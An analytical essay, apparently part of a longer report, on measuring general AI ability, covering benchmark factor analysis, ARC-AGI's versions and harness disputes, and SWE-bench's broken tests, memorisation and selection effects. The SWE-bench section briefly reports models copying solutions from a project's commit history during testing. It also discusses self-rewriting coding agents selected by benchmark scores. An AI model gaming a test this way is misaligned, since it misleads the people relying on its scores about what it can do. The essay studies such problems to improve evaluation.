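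Researchers agree much less about a second factor. Burnham found one that was barely stronger than chance. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating software over many steps but poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. A colleague recognised this combination as a description of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were from OpenAI, so Burnham named the factor "Claudiness". In Krakauer's data, the second component explains about 7% of the variation and separates school arithmetic and short programming tasks from competition mathematics and doctoral-level science. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* finds up to three components stronger than chance, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) observes that the number depends as much on the researcher's rule for keeping factors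 as on the data.

Krakauer argues that models are becoming more specialised in ways the common factor doesn't capture. After he removed this factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. But this average mostly follows from the arithmetic of removing the factor. His five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in it, so a model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. A model that does better than expected on one benchmark must therefore do worse than expected on others, which alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25. He also reports that the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among the four latest models, though he acknowledges that such a small sample can't confirm a second factor.

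Hardy and colleagues had far more data, from over 4,000 models on a public leaderboard, although many were variants of the same few originals. They compared six possible structures and chose one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. A benchmark score therefore reflects both general ability and something specific to that benchmark, so a model can improve its score without becoming more able in general.

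### Why the scores rise together

A common factor is a pattern in the scores that could have several causes. Burnham describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so anything that raises that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on them at the same time. Similarly, rich countries tend to win medals in both swimming and rowing because they can afford coaches for both, even though swimming coaches don't help the rowers. Krakauer mentions shared data as another possible cause. Developers train their models on much the same web text, and a model that has absorbed more of it will do better on many tests.

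The effect of model size is evidence against a purely contingent world. *CogBattery* found that the first component correlated at 0.84 with the logarithm of model size among models of the same family. Developers usually train the models in a family similarly, so extra work on each separate ability is unlikely to explain why the larger ones do better. Shared data could still explain the result, however, because a larger network can absorb more of the same text.

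Claudiness is weak evidence in the other direction. Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer use, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham considers developers' heavy spending on training environments for particular industries stronger evidence, because it would be less necessary if training in one field improved all the others. But he notes that developers might spend this money even if training did generalise in this way. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, training agents in one domain often made them worse in others, which also favours the contingent view.

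Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual that they cannot have seen in training, and checking whether the results follow the common factor. They should in the deep world, but in the contingent world high scores on other tests would do little to predict the results. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Researchers also pay more attention to new benchmarks on which the leading models do badly, which would make the common factor look weaker than it is.

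A developer could run a cleaner test by removing one subject, such as music theory, from the training text of several models and then teaching it to all of them with the same short course. If the models with the highest general scores learned it fastest, the common factor would reflect an ability to learn as well as the range of material in the training data. Existing benchmarks mostly don't show this. According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac concluded from an earlier analysis of 591 models that their common factor, which explained about 66% of the variation, was better described as achievement than as intelligence. The factor resembled crystallised intelligence, or acquired knowledge, and they found little evidence of fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems.

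Factor analysis also misses any ability that all the tested systems lack, because it uses only the differences between them. If every model forgot each conversation as soon as it ended, they would all score zero on a test of remembering the conversation a week later. Since the scores would not vary, the test could not affect the common factor.

### Profiles of abilities

A profile of separate scores would show such a gap. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed one in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), which defines AGI as an AI at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. As Krakauer explains, they based the profile on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of human test results. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. Hendrycks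 and colleagues score ten broad abilities and weight them equally in a total score. Learning after training comes under long-term memory storage, which they identify as a critical weakness of AI systems at the time.

Burnell and colleagues, including Shane Legg, also use ten headings, but they do not add up the scores. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once. A tester would give the same held-out tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the percentage of people the system beat on each faculty. To match at least half of the sample overall, a system must score above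 the median on all ten, so outstanding reasoning cannot make up for poor memory.

This avoids deciding how much each faculty counts, although the tester still has to combine several tasks into a score for each one. It also assumes that tasks which measure one ability in people do the same in machines. *CogBattery* gives some reason to doubt this, because a correlation between working-memory tasks was 0.32 in people but only 0.08 in models, even though the models' scores were highly reliable. Some other pairs of tasks were more closely related in models than in people, so the human categories may fit some abilities better than others.

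The software around a model also affects what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. But if a system can search the internet during a history test, its score no longer measures its memory of historical events.

Burnell and colleagues treat learning and memory as separate faculties. A system that recalls old facts but cannot take in a correction has failed at learning, while one that takes in the correction and later loses it has failed at memory. Under learning, they include forming concepts, learning from rewards, learning by watching others, and picking up a new language. A language model may do some of these within a conversation by using examples in the text. They consider this insufficient for robust behaviour, and say that systems should also retain new knowledge and skills over time.

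They have not yet published profiles of real systems, and the three in their paper are hypothetical. They also list learning among the faculties where existing benchmarks have large gaps.

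## ARC-AGI: a benchmark meant to measure learning rather than skill

ARC-AGI is the best-known attempt to test learning directly. In 2019, Chollet created the first version, a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to go with his definition of intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he later founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, has released two more versions and holds yearly contests with cash prizes.

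### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as the efficiency with which it acquires skills over a range of tasks. For one task and one way of training, and leaving out the weights, his formula for a system that reaches a given standard is

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training does not provide. It is 0 if the simplest rule that fits the training examples also solves the test, and close to 1 if that rule hardly helps.

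Suppose two programs learn a card game to the same standard. The difficulty is 0.6, and both programs start with priors of 0.1. The first needs 0.2 of experience and scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second needs 1.1 and scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. An ordinary benchmark would rate them equal because they play equally well.

Developers can "buy" skill, as Chollet puts it, with built-in knowledge or training data. Both add to the denominator, so they lower the score of a system that needed them to reach the standard. If a developer trains a system so thoroughly that the test contains nothing new, the difficulty is 0, and so is the score, however well the system plays. Chollet's lookup table would score 0 for this reason once it had an entry for practically every situation.

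Chollet's formula is no easier to apply than Legg and Hutter's universal measure, because it also relies on the lengths of shortest programs and someone still has to choose and weight the tasks. His puzzles are a practical substitute, meant to hold priors and experience roughly constant. They require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as simple geometry and the idea that objects persist and can collide. Each puzzle has its own rule and comes with only a few examples, so neither a person nor a program should gain much from practice.

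### A grid puzzle, and what solved ARC-AGI-1

The puzzles consist of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The first example in a puzzle might show a red shape of nine cells and two blue shapes of three cells each on a black background, next to the same grid with only the red shape left. The rule could be to keep whatever is red or to keep the largest shape. In the second example, the largest shape is green and a small red one disappears, so the rule can't be to keep whatever is red. The solver then gets a new grid with a large yellow shape and several small ones, and must produce the answer cell by cell. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) lists removing everything except the largest structure as one of the rules, along with moving objects as if gravity pulled on them. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

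The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the secret test puzzles by program search. In this method, the entrant writes a library of operations, such as rotating a grid or recolouring a shape, and a computer tries sequences of them until one turns every example input into the right output. With 100 operations there are a million sequences of three but a trillion of six, so the method finds only short solutions. It also depends on its author's ideas about which rules are likely, which are priors in Chollet's terms.

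In 2024 the best score rose to 53.5% with test-time training. In this method, a program creates many variants of each puzzle's few examples by rotating the grids and swapping the colours, then briefly trains a neural network on them before using it to solve the puzzle. Late that year, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 also did well. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) calls ARC-AGI-1 the only benchmark of the time to identify precisely when leading AI systems began to reason fluidly. It cites the scores of language models that answer without reasoning first, which stayed near the bottom as the models grew over several years and were still poor in March 2026. This suggests that the puzzles measured something that models did not gain from more text and larger networks alone.

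A high score doesn't show general ability, however. Cognizant, a consultancy, trained a network with 75 million connections only on ARC puzzles. With two attempts per puzzle, it solved about 76% of the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, after little more than four hours of training and testing on one graphics processor. Cognizant says this score is in the range of much larger reasoning models, but those can also write programs and discuss history. The researchers had originally meant to train a scoring function to guide an evolutionary search towards the right grid. This worked less well than they had hoped, and the model they had built only to supply candidates for the search turned out to solve the puzzles better.

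### ARC-AGI-2, and a model that knew the colours

The Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle, and people now needed about 300 seconds on average. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, May 2025) reported scores of about 3% for the best AI systems. A team from the chip company NVIDIA won that year's contest with 24%. It trained a fairly small language model on generated puzzles and then used test-time training. At the end of 2026 four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. The best solved 91.25% with open-source AI and no internet access, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

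*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) singles out the refinement loop among the methods behind this rise. In a refinement loop, a system proposes a solution to a puzzle, checks it against the examples and revises it repeatedly. The paper also warns of a new kind of contamination, because reasoning models do best in fields their training covers well, and ARC has become one of those fields.

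Developers can train a model for the test even when the test puzzles are secret. They can have a model invent and solve puzzles in the style of the public ones, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. After a few million rounds, the secret puzzles will hardly differ from those the model has practised. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this has happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while reasoning about a puzzle. The prompt presented the puzzle in numbers, without mentioning ARC or saying which colour each number stood for, yet the model matched the numbers to the correct colours.

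This is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC data in training, but it doesn't establish whether the exposure raised its score, or by how much. Anyone could learn the colour code by reading discussions of the public puzzles. A tester could estimate the effect by disguising the puzzles, such as by replacing the square cells with hexagonal ones and the digits with letters. If a model's score fell much more than people's scores did, the model would have been relying on the familiar format.

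The Foundation goes further and concludes that AI reasoning is tied to knowledge of a subject, while human reasoning is not. This contrast is too sharp. Human reasoning can also depend on the subject, so the difference between people and models may be one of degree. In psychologist Peter Wason's puzzle, people must decide which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. Most get it wrong when the cards show letters and numbers, but right when the same puzzle is about catching under-age drinkers.

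Chollet's formula for intelligence divides a system's skill by its priors and experience, but ARC-AGI-2 measures only the skill. A score of 91% shows skill at puzzles that are new in their details. Converting that score into a measure of intelligence would require knowing what the system was trained on, and for a large model nobody outside the company knows this. Two systems with the same score may therefore differ enormously in intelligence as Chollet defines it.

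### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, LS20, the player moves through a maze and has to notice that stepping on a switch changes an icon on a distant part of the screen. Later levels combine what the player has learned in earlier ones.

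In the new format, the test-taker must gather its own information, whereas the earlier puzzles supplied the examples. The Foundation also changed how it keeps tests secret. It published only 25 games and made the other 110 harder and deliberately different. To check that its games were not variations on each other, it asked whether two games could both be solved by one program half as long as their separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. It also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show that results on those games prove nothing.

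Ten members of the public tried each game, with no training or instructions, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The Foundation considered only games that at least two of the ten had completed. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule and does not mean that a typical person can solve them all.

### The scoring formula

The score for a completed level is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)².

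If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI system takes 100, it gets (10 ÷ 100)² = 0.01, or 1%. With 20 actions it gets 25%. Squaring penalises systems that try one thing after another without working out the rules. (In official runs the 1% case should not arise, because the Foundation stops a system once it has used five times the human median. The lowest score for a completed level is therefore about 4%.)

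The scoring rules changed soon after the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, from March, gives the human baseline as the second-best of ten players and the maximum score for a level as 100%. The current rules, from an April revision of the paper, use the upper-median player among those who completed the level as the baseline and let a system earn up to 115% on a level for beating people. If five people completed a level in 8, 10, 14, 15 and 20 actions, the baseline would be 10 under the old rules and 14 under the new. An AI system that took 20 actions would then score 25% under the old rules and 49% under the new. The revised text limits a level's score to 115%, but its formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow about 132%.

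The extra credit can only make up for slower levels in the same game. Later levels count more. In a five-level game, the levels are worth 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the game's score, in order. A system that completes only the first three gets at most 6/15, or 40%, however few actions it takes. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

This score comes closer to Chollet's definition than the percentage of puzzles solved, because it penalises a system for the experience it gathers during the game. It still ignores what the system learned in training. It also counts only actions, not thinking, so a system could spend a week of computation on every move and still get full marks.

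At launch, the leading models scored so low that the benchmark could hardly rank them. In the March figures, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. The order reversed in the April revision, with Opus 4.6 at 0.50% and Gemini at 0.40%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% and 0.18% for two later models, and bases its findings on 160 replays of their games rather than on the scores. A developer trying to improve a model by this score alone would have had little guidance, as Clune predicted for measures of general intelligence.

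A much simpler system had already done better in a 2025 contest on preview games, scoring 12.58%. Its neural network learned to predict which actions would change the screen, so it could skip the useless ones. The preview had different games, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, this is the pattern Goertzel and Wigmore expected, with a narrow program ahead of unfinished general systems, though it did not last the year.

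### From Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.6 Sol

A language model needs software, called a harness, to play a game. The harness sends the model each new screen, passes the model's moves to the game and controls what the model can remember. At the launch, the Foundation gave every model the same brief instructions and no tools, arguing that a generally intelligent system should not need help designed for the task.

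The Foundation had tested harnesses that researchers built while working with three public games. It tried them on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University that lets the model run code to search its own history, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The Decoder describes TR87 as a known environment, and the Foundation concludes that success with a specially built harness does not carry over to unseen games. But TR87 is not among the three games the Foundation says the researchers worked with. If they had not seen it, the harness carried over to one new game and failed on another. That would be a poor result for a general method, but it would show some effect beyond the games the harness was built for.

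OpenAI complained about memory, a more basic matter than strategy. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action and kept only the moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, enough for about 40 screens of 4,096 cells each. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each turn, and eventually lost the record of what it had tried.

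OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning between moves and summarised a long history instead of losing the start of it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI also estimated from the official records that the average human tester scored 48%. This average is below 100% because the baseline comes from people who completed a level, while testers who gave up on a level scored zero for it.

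### The two scores of GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on 55 secret games with both kinds of memory. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, much as OpenAI had proposed in July. ARC Prize published the results, including the cost of each run, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

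| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

Less reasoning usually made the runs more expensive, because the model then needed more moves. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning switched off. So the amount of reasoning matters very little with the adapter, though it matters a great deal with the Standard harness. This is probably because a model that can't keep its earlier conclusions has to work them out again.

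The argument for using 62.7% is that it can be fairly compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which was scored on the same terms. Many news reports, including TNW's, compared that 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% instead. A common harness also prevents developers from adding help designed for these games, and people can inspect the notes the model writes for itself but not the preserved reasoning.

The argument for using the 99.9% score is that the adapter contains no knowledge of the games. It uses documented features that any developer can call, and OpenAI trains and sells its models to work that way. The people who set the human baseline could also remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and nobody regarded this as outside help. A test that discards the model's earlier reasoning shows how well it takes notes, which is worth knowing but is not what ARC-AGI-3 was built to measure. The adapter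 figure is fairer for comparing models with people, while the Standard figure is better for tracking progress from one model to the next. ARC Prize intends to publish both from now on.

The adapter accounts for the difference between Astra's two scores, but it doesn't explain why Astra did so much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had reached 38.3% with essentially the same two features, and on the easier public games. TNW's headline therefore goes too far in crediting the harness and not the model.

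Astra's efficiency is more surprising than the number of games it solved. ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* puts the average reduction at 51.7%. These figures almost certainly come from runs with the adapter, since a system that beat the median on nearly every level could not have scored only 62.7%. Astra was evidently not trying moves at random, since it described the games to itself as sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking where things were.

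But it was far more expensive than people. Even with the adapter, its best run cost about $340 per game. The human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI also achieved some of this efficiency through training. A developer could generate thousands of similar games and train on them, as DeepMind did with AdA in XLand. The ARC Prize Foundation considers this a form of overfitting and wants to exclude it from its official scores. It can keep its own games secret, but it cannot inspect a company's training data. If Astra had practised on such games, its small number of actions would measure how quickly it learns games of a familiar kind, and Chollet's formula would give it a lower score for the same result.

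### Perception or planning

In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026), the independent researcher Banwait offers another explanation for the low early scores. He argues that models fail at ARC-AGI-3 because they cannot see the games properly, not because they plan badly. A model that receives a screen as 4,096 numbers has to work out which cells lie above one another before it can recognise a wall.

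Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of LS20 in four forms. With the screen given as raw numbers, the model used between 200 and 300 actions and failed. With a picture of the same screen, it needed 12 to 24. A written description of the layout brought this down to 12, and permission to write code brought it down to 6. The human baseline is about 10. The difference between numbers and picture is large, but he tried each form only once, on one easy level.

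In another comparison, the model failed a harder level from screenshots alone. When Banwait added a briefing on what each object did and how the objects depended on each other, the model solved the level in 6 actions. He concludes that it could already plan and had only lacked a correct perception of the game. But the briefing also told the model what the player is supposed to discover. A player can see a lever clearly without knowing that it opens a door. ARC-AGI-3 tests this kind of discovery as exploration and modelling, so the comparison does not separate perception from those two abilities.

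Banwait's larger experiment weakens his thesis further. He built a system around a freely available model, with a program that analyses each screen and gives the model a description of the shapes, the enclosed areas and the likely role of each object. The system scored 59.4% on the public games without these descriptions and 63.5% with them, so most of its performance must have come from elsewhere, such as the way it lets the model write and run code. On 23 further games, the program always described the geometry correctly, but it guessed the objects' roles correctly only between 6% and 50% of the time. Working out what the objects were for still required experiments in the game.

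His system scored 16.53 on the secret games of the official contest, where systems must run offline on one graphics processor within nine hours. The winner of the first interim prize had scored 1.21. ARC Prize mentions that another early entrant had found results on the public games to be an unreliable guide to results on the secret ones. The fall from about 60% to 16.53 is consistent with this, although the time limit will also have lowered the score. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the company Tufa Labs had reached 72.56% by the end of the contest in December. People designed these systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3, so part of the score reflects the designers' intelligence. Still, the games were new to the systems, so nobody could have achieved this by memorising moves.

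### After the benchmark

OpenAI took Astra's score of 99.9% as a sign that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize disagreed on the day of the launch, writing that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and Knoop wrote that evidence for such a claim was lacking. To an outsider this can look like changing the standard after it was met, because the Foundation had written in its paper that a system beats ARC-AGI-3 when it matches human efficiency on games it sees for the first time, and Astra had done so with the adapter.

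In 2019, Chollet answered a similar complaint, often made against critics of AI, that each time a machine masters a task, they decide the task never required intelligence. He replied that a machine could demonstrate intelligence only through a task that consists of acquiring skills across a broad range of tasks. ARC-AGI-3 was an attempt at such a task, but its range is not very broad. All the games are short, take place on a small grid and have a definite way to win, and none involves language or another person's wishes. ASCII.jp reports that ARC Prize likewise called the benchmark a limited evaluation in closed environments.

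The Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It builds each benchmark around something that is easy for people but hard for AI systems. A system that fails such a test doesn't meet the definition, but one that passes may still fall short in other ways, so no version of ARC-AGI could establish that a system is AGI.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, made a related objection on the same day. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the system impressive and feels vindicated by its use of symbolic rules, which he had advocated for years. But he considers the key question to be how robust this ability is, which nobody yet knows. He suspects that Astra will do best where a program can check the answer and will have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He made this prediction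 within hours of the launch and without access to the model.

Some early results were consistent with the view that ARC-AGI-3 does not measure an ability that underlies most others. TNW reports that Astra scored eight times as high as its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, but both scored 61 on a broad index of other benchmarks compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. If ARC-AGI-3 measured such an ability, we would expect so large a gain to raise scores on other benchmarks too. However, the index may have been too easy to show the improvement, and Artificial Analysis soon replaced it with a version that has harder tasks.

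The Foundation plans to release a new version every year up to ARC-AGI-5, according to an interview with Knoop summarised in TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). ARC-AGI-4 has not yet appeared. Its designers can expect it to stay difficult for less time than ARC-AGI-1, which did so for about five years, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 99.9% with the adapter in just over five months.

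## SWE-bench: what targeting does to a benchmark

Outsiders can't tell how much AI developers practised for ARC-AGI, but there is more evidence about SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. Its tasks come from public software projects, so anyone can examine the tests and correct answers, and check how much of them a model has memorised. Developers often quote SWE-bench scores when they release a model, and some researchers have used them to select agents that rewrite their own code.

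### A bug report and two sets of tests

Each task starts from a real problem reported on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. In one task, the problem is that the web framework Django accepts usernames that end in an invisible line break. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the repair, and has to change the code to fix the problem. A program runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other already passes and should still pass, to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

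*SWE-bench* (2023) introduced 2,294 such tasks from 12 Python projects. Claude 2, the best model tested, solved 1.96% of them, or about 45. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, lists 850 tasks from Django and 386 from the algebra software SymPy, so more than half of the score depends on two projects.

Many of the original tasks were unfair because the description was vague or the tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers for each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score on this set was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Claude 2 was tested on a different, less fair set of tasks, but that explains little of the improvement since then. Even if all 45 tasks it solved had been among the 500, it would have scored only 9%.

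### Tests that reject correct repairs

OpenAI then investigated why progress had slowed. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes its audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests loads a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a fix that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for things the description didn't specify. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

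The auditors had picked tasks that models tended to fail, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500. A good programmer with no inside knowledge could therefore expect to score little more than 84%, and the best models were already close to that. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

The company Scale AI had released this successor in September 2025, with harder and more varied tasks. Its paper, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), reported that the four models that led on Verified also led here, but with much lower scores. The leading models' scores on the 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher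 making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, judges 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The two estimates are closer than they look, because OpenAI also counts tasks that are too easy to pass.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. The engineers found that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was that the tests accept an incomplete repair. A model that passed all of these and every sound task could reach about 80% without prior exposure to any answers. The audit of Verified would have missed most such lenient tests because it covered only tasks that models often failed. The share of faulty tasks in Verified may therefore be higher than 16.4%.

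### Tasks the models had seen before

A model is unlikely to solve every sound task flawlessly, though, and it can also pass a faulty test by knowing the answer. OpenAI tested what models remembered of SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns per task. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini needed only the ID of the Django username task to recite the description and the corrected line of code. GPT-5 could see the solution and might have revealed it, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

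OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model remembered or how much this raised its score. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a new option named "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this option in about version 4.1. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, which is about how much the best score had risen in the previous six months. Some of the 31 solutions may have been lucky guesses, but memory may also have helped with ordinary tasks.

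Leaks and faulty tests therefore make each other worse. Once models can solve nearly all the fair tasks, most of the remaining points go to models that have learned from leaks what the unfair tests require. So the score becomes less informative as models improve, which is one way Goodhart's law takes effect.

A model can also find the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings. Some models had copied solutions from the project's commit history, the record of changes to its code.

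### Practice on the same kind of task

Even if no test item leaks, a developer can raise the score by training a model on thousands of other bug reports. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this training on the test task, and argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that it distorts comparisons between models. A model that has practised repairing software may really be better at it, so this isn't cheating. But if only one of two models has practised, its higher score is poor evidence that it would also be better at other work. They propose giving both models the same practice before comparing them.

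Gains from such practice can be narrow even within programming. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a program that improves coding agents by rewriting their software. They ran it on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages that consists mostly of writing single-file programs from scratch. The agent's score rose from 50.8% to 77.9%. The same agent's score fell from 16.7% to 13.3% on a small sample of SWE-bench Pro and rose from 41.7% to 43.3% on a multilingual version of SWE-bench. The last two changes are small enough that they could be chance, so the 27-point gain on Polyglot brought no clear improvement on either of the other benchmarks.

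### The best of 25 variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises developers for testing many variants of a model on a public leaderboard and publishing only the best result. This raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. The usual assumption is that errors in a score are random and average zero, though Jo and Wilson dispute this for language models. Under that assumption, the errors cancel out when many scores are averaged, but not when a developer picks the highest one.

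Suppose a developer tests 25 equally able variants whose scores have independent, normally distributed errors. The standard error is the typical size of these errors. Each variant has a 97.3% chance of scoring less than 1.92 standard errors above its true level. The chance that all 25 do so is 0.973²⁵, or about 50%, so the best score exceeds that mark about half the time. The best score averages slightly more, at 1.97 standard errors above the true level, because its distribution has a longer tail at the top.

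If a variant truly solves 70% of tasks, its score on a 500-task benchmark has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. The best score out of 25 such variants will average about 74%. With only 60 tasks, the standard error is 5.9 points and the best score out of 25 will average nearly 82%. This inflation is smaller if the variants tend to fail the same tasks, as versions of one model often will. A tester can remove it by retesting the winner on new tasks, where its expected score is 70%.

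### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Automated searches for better agents are particularly exposed to this effect because they produce dozens of candidates and can test most of them on only a few tasks. The best-known such search is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program devised by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The program rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will be an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with benchmark tests. Clune co-wrote the paper, and its method combines a fixed score with his preference for collecting stepping stones.

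Each agent consists of a language model, which never changes, and the software around it: the instructions, the tools for reading and editing files, and the order of work. The search starts with one agent in an archive. At each step it picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few children. The parent reads the records of its own tests, proposes an improvement, and programs it into a copy of its code. The new agent attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and the most promising agents go on to 200. Every agent that still works enters the archive and can later become a parent, even if it scores worse than its own parent.

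In 80 steps over about two weeks, the best score on samples from SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The language model stayed the same, so the gain came entirely from the software around it. The best agent could view and replace individual lines instead of whole files, and it made several attempts at a task and had a model choose between them. Twice in its ancestry, a change lowered the score before later changes raised it to a new high. The search did worse when Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that every agent had to build on the latest version. It also did worse when the original agent made all the changes instead of the improved agents.

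Scores on the tasks used to select an agent can overstate its improvement, as the Polyglot results show. Zhang and colleagues selected agents by their scores on 50 tasks. The winner scored 38.0% on these tasks and 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the original agent, which had not been selected this way, scored 14.0% and 14.2%. The improvement was therefore nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark. Part of the difference must be due to luck in the selection, and part may come from changes that suited those 50 tasks in particular.

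Zhang and colleagues argue that the remaining improvement reflects general skill, because it carried over to other models and benchmarks. The software they had evolved with an older Claude raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench from 19.0% to 59.5%. An agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent evolved on Polyglot. But the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original agent and 50.0% for the one evolved on SWE-bench. Repairs in SWE-bench often involve several files, which agents learn little about from writing Polyglot's single-file programs. So the choice of benchmark to target can matter a great deal, even when both measure programming.

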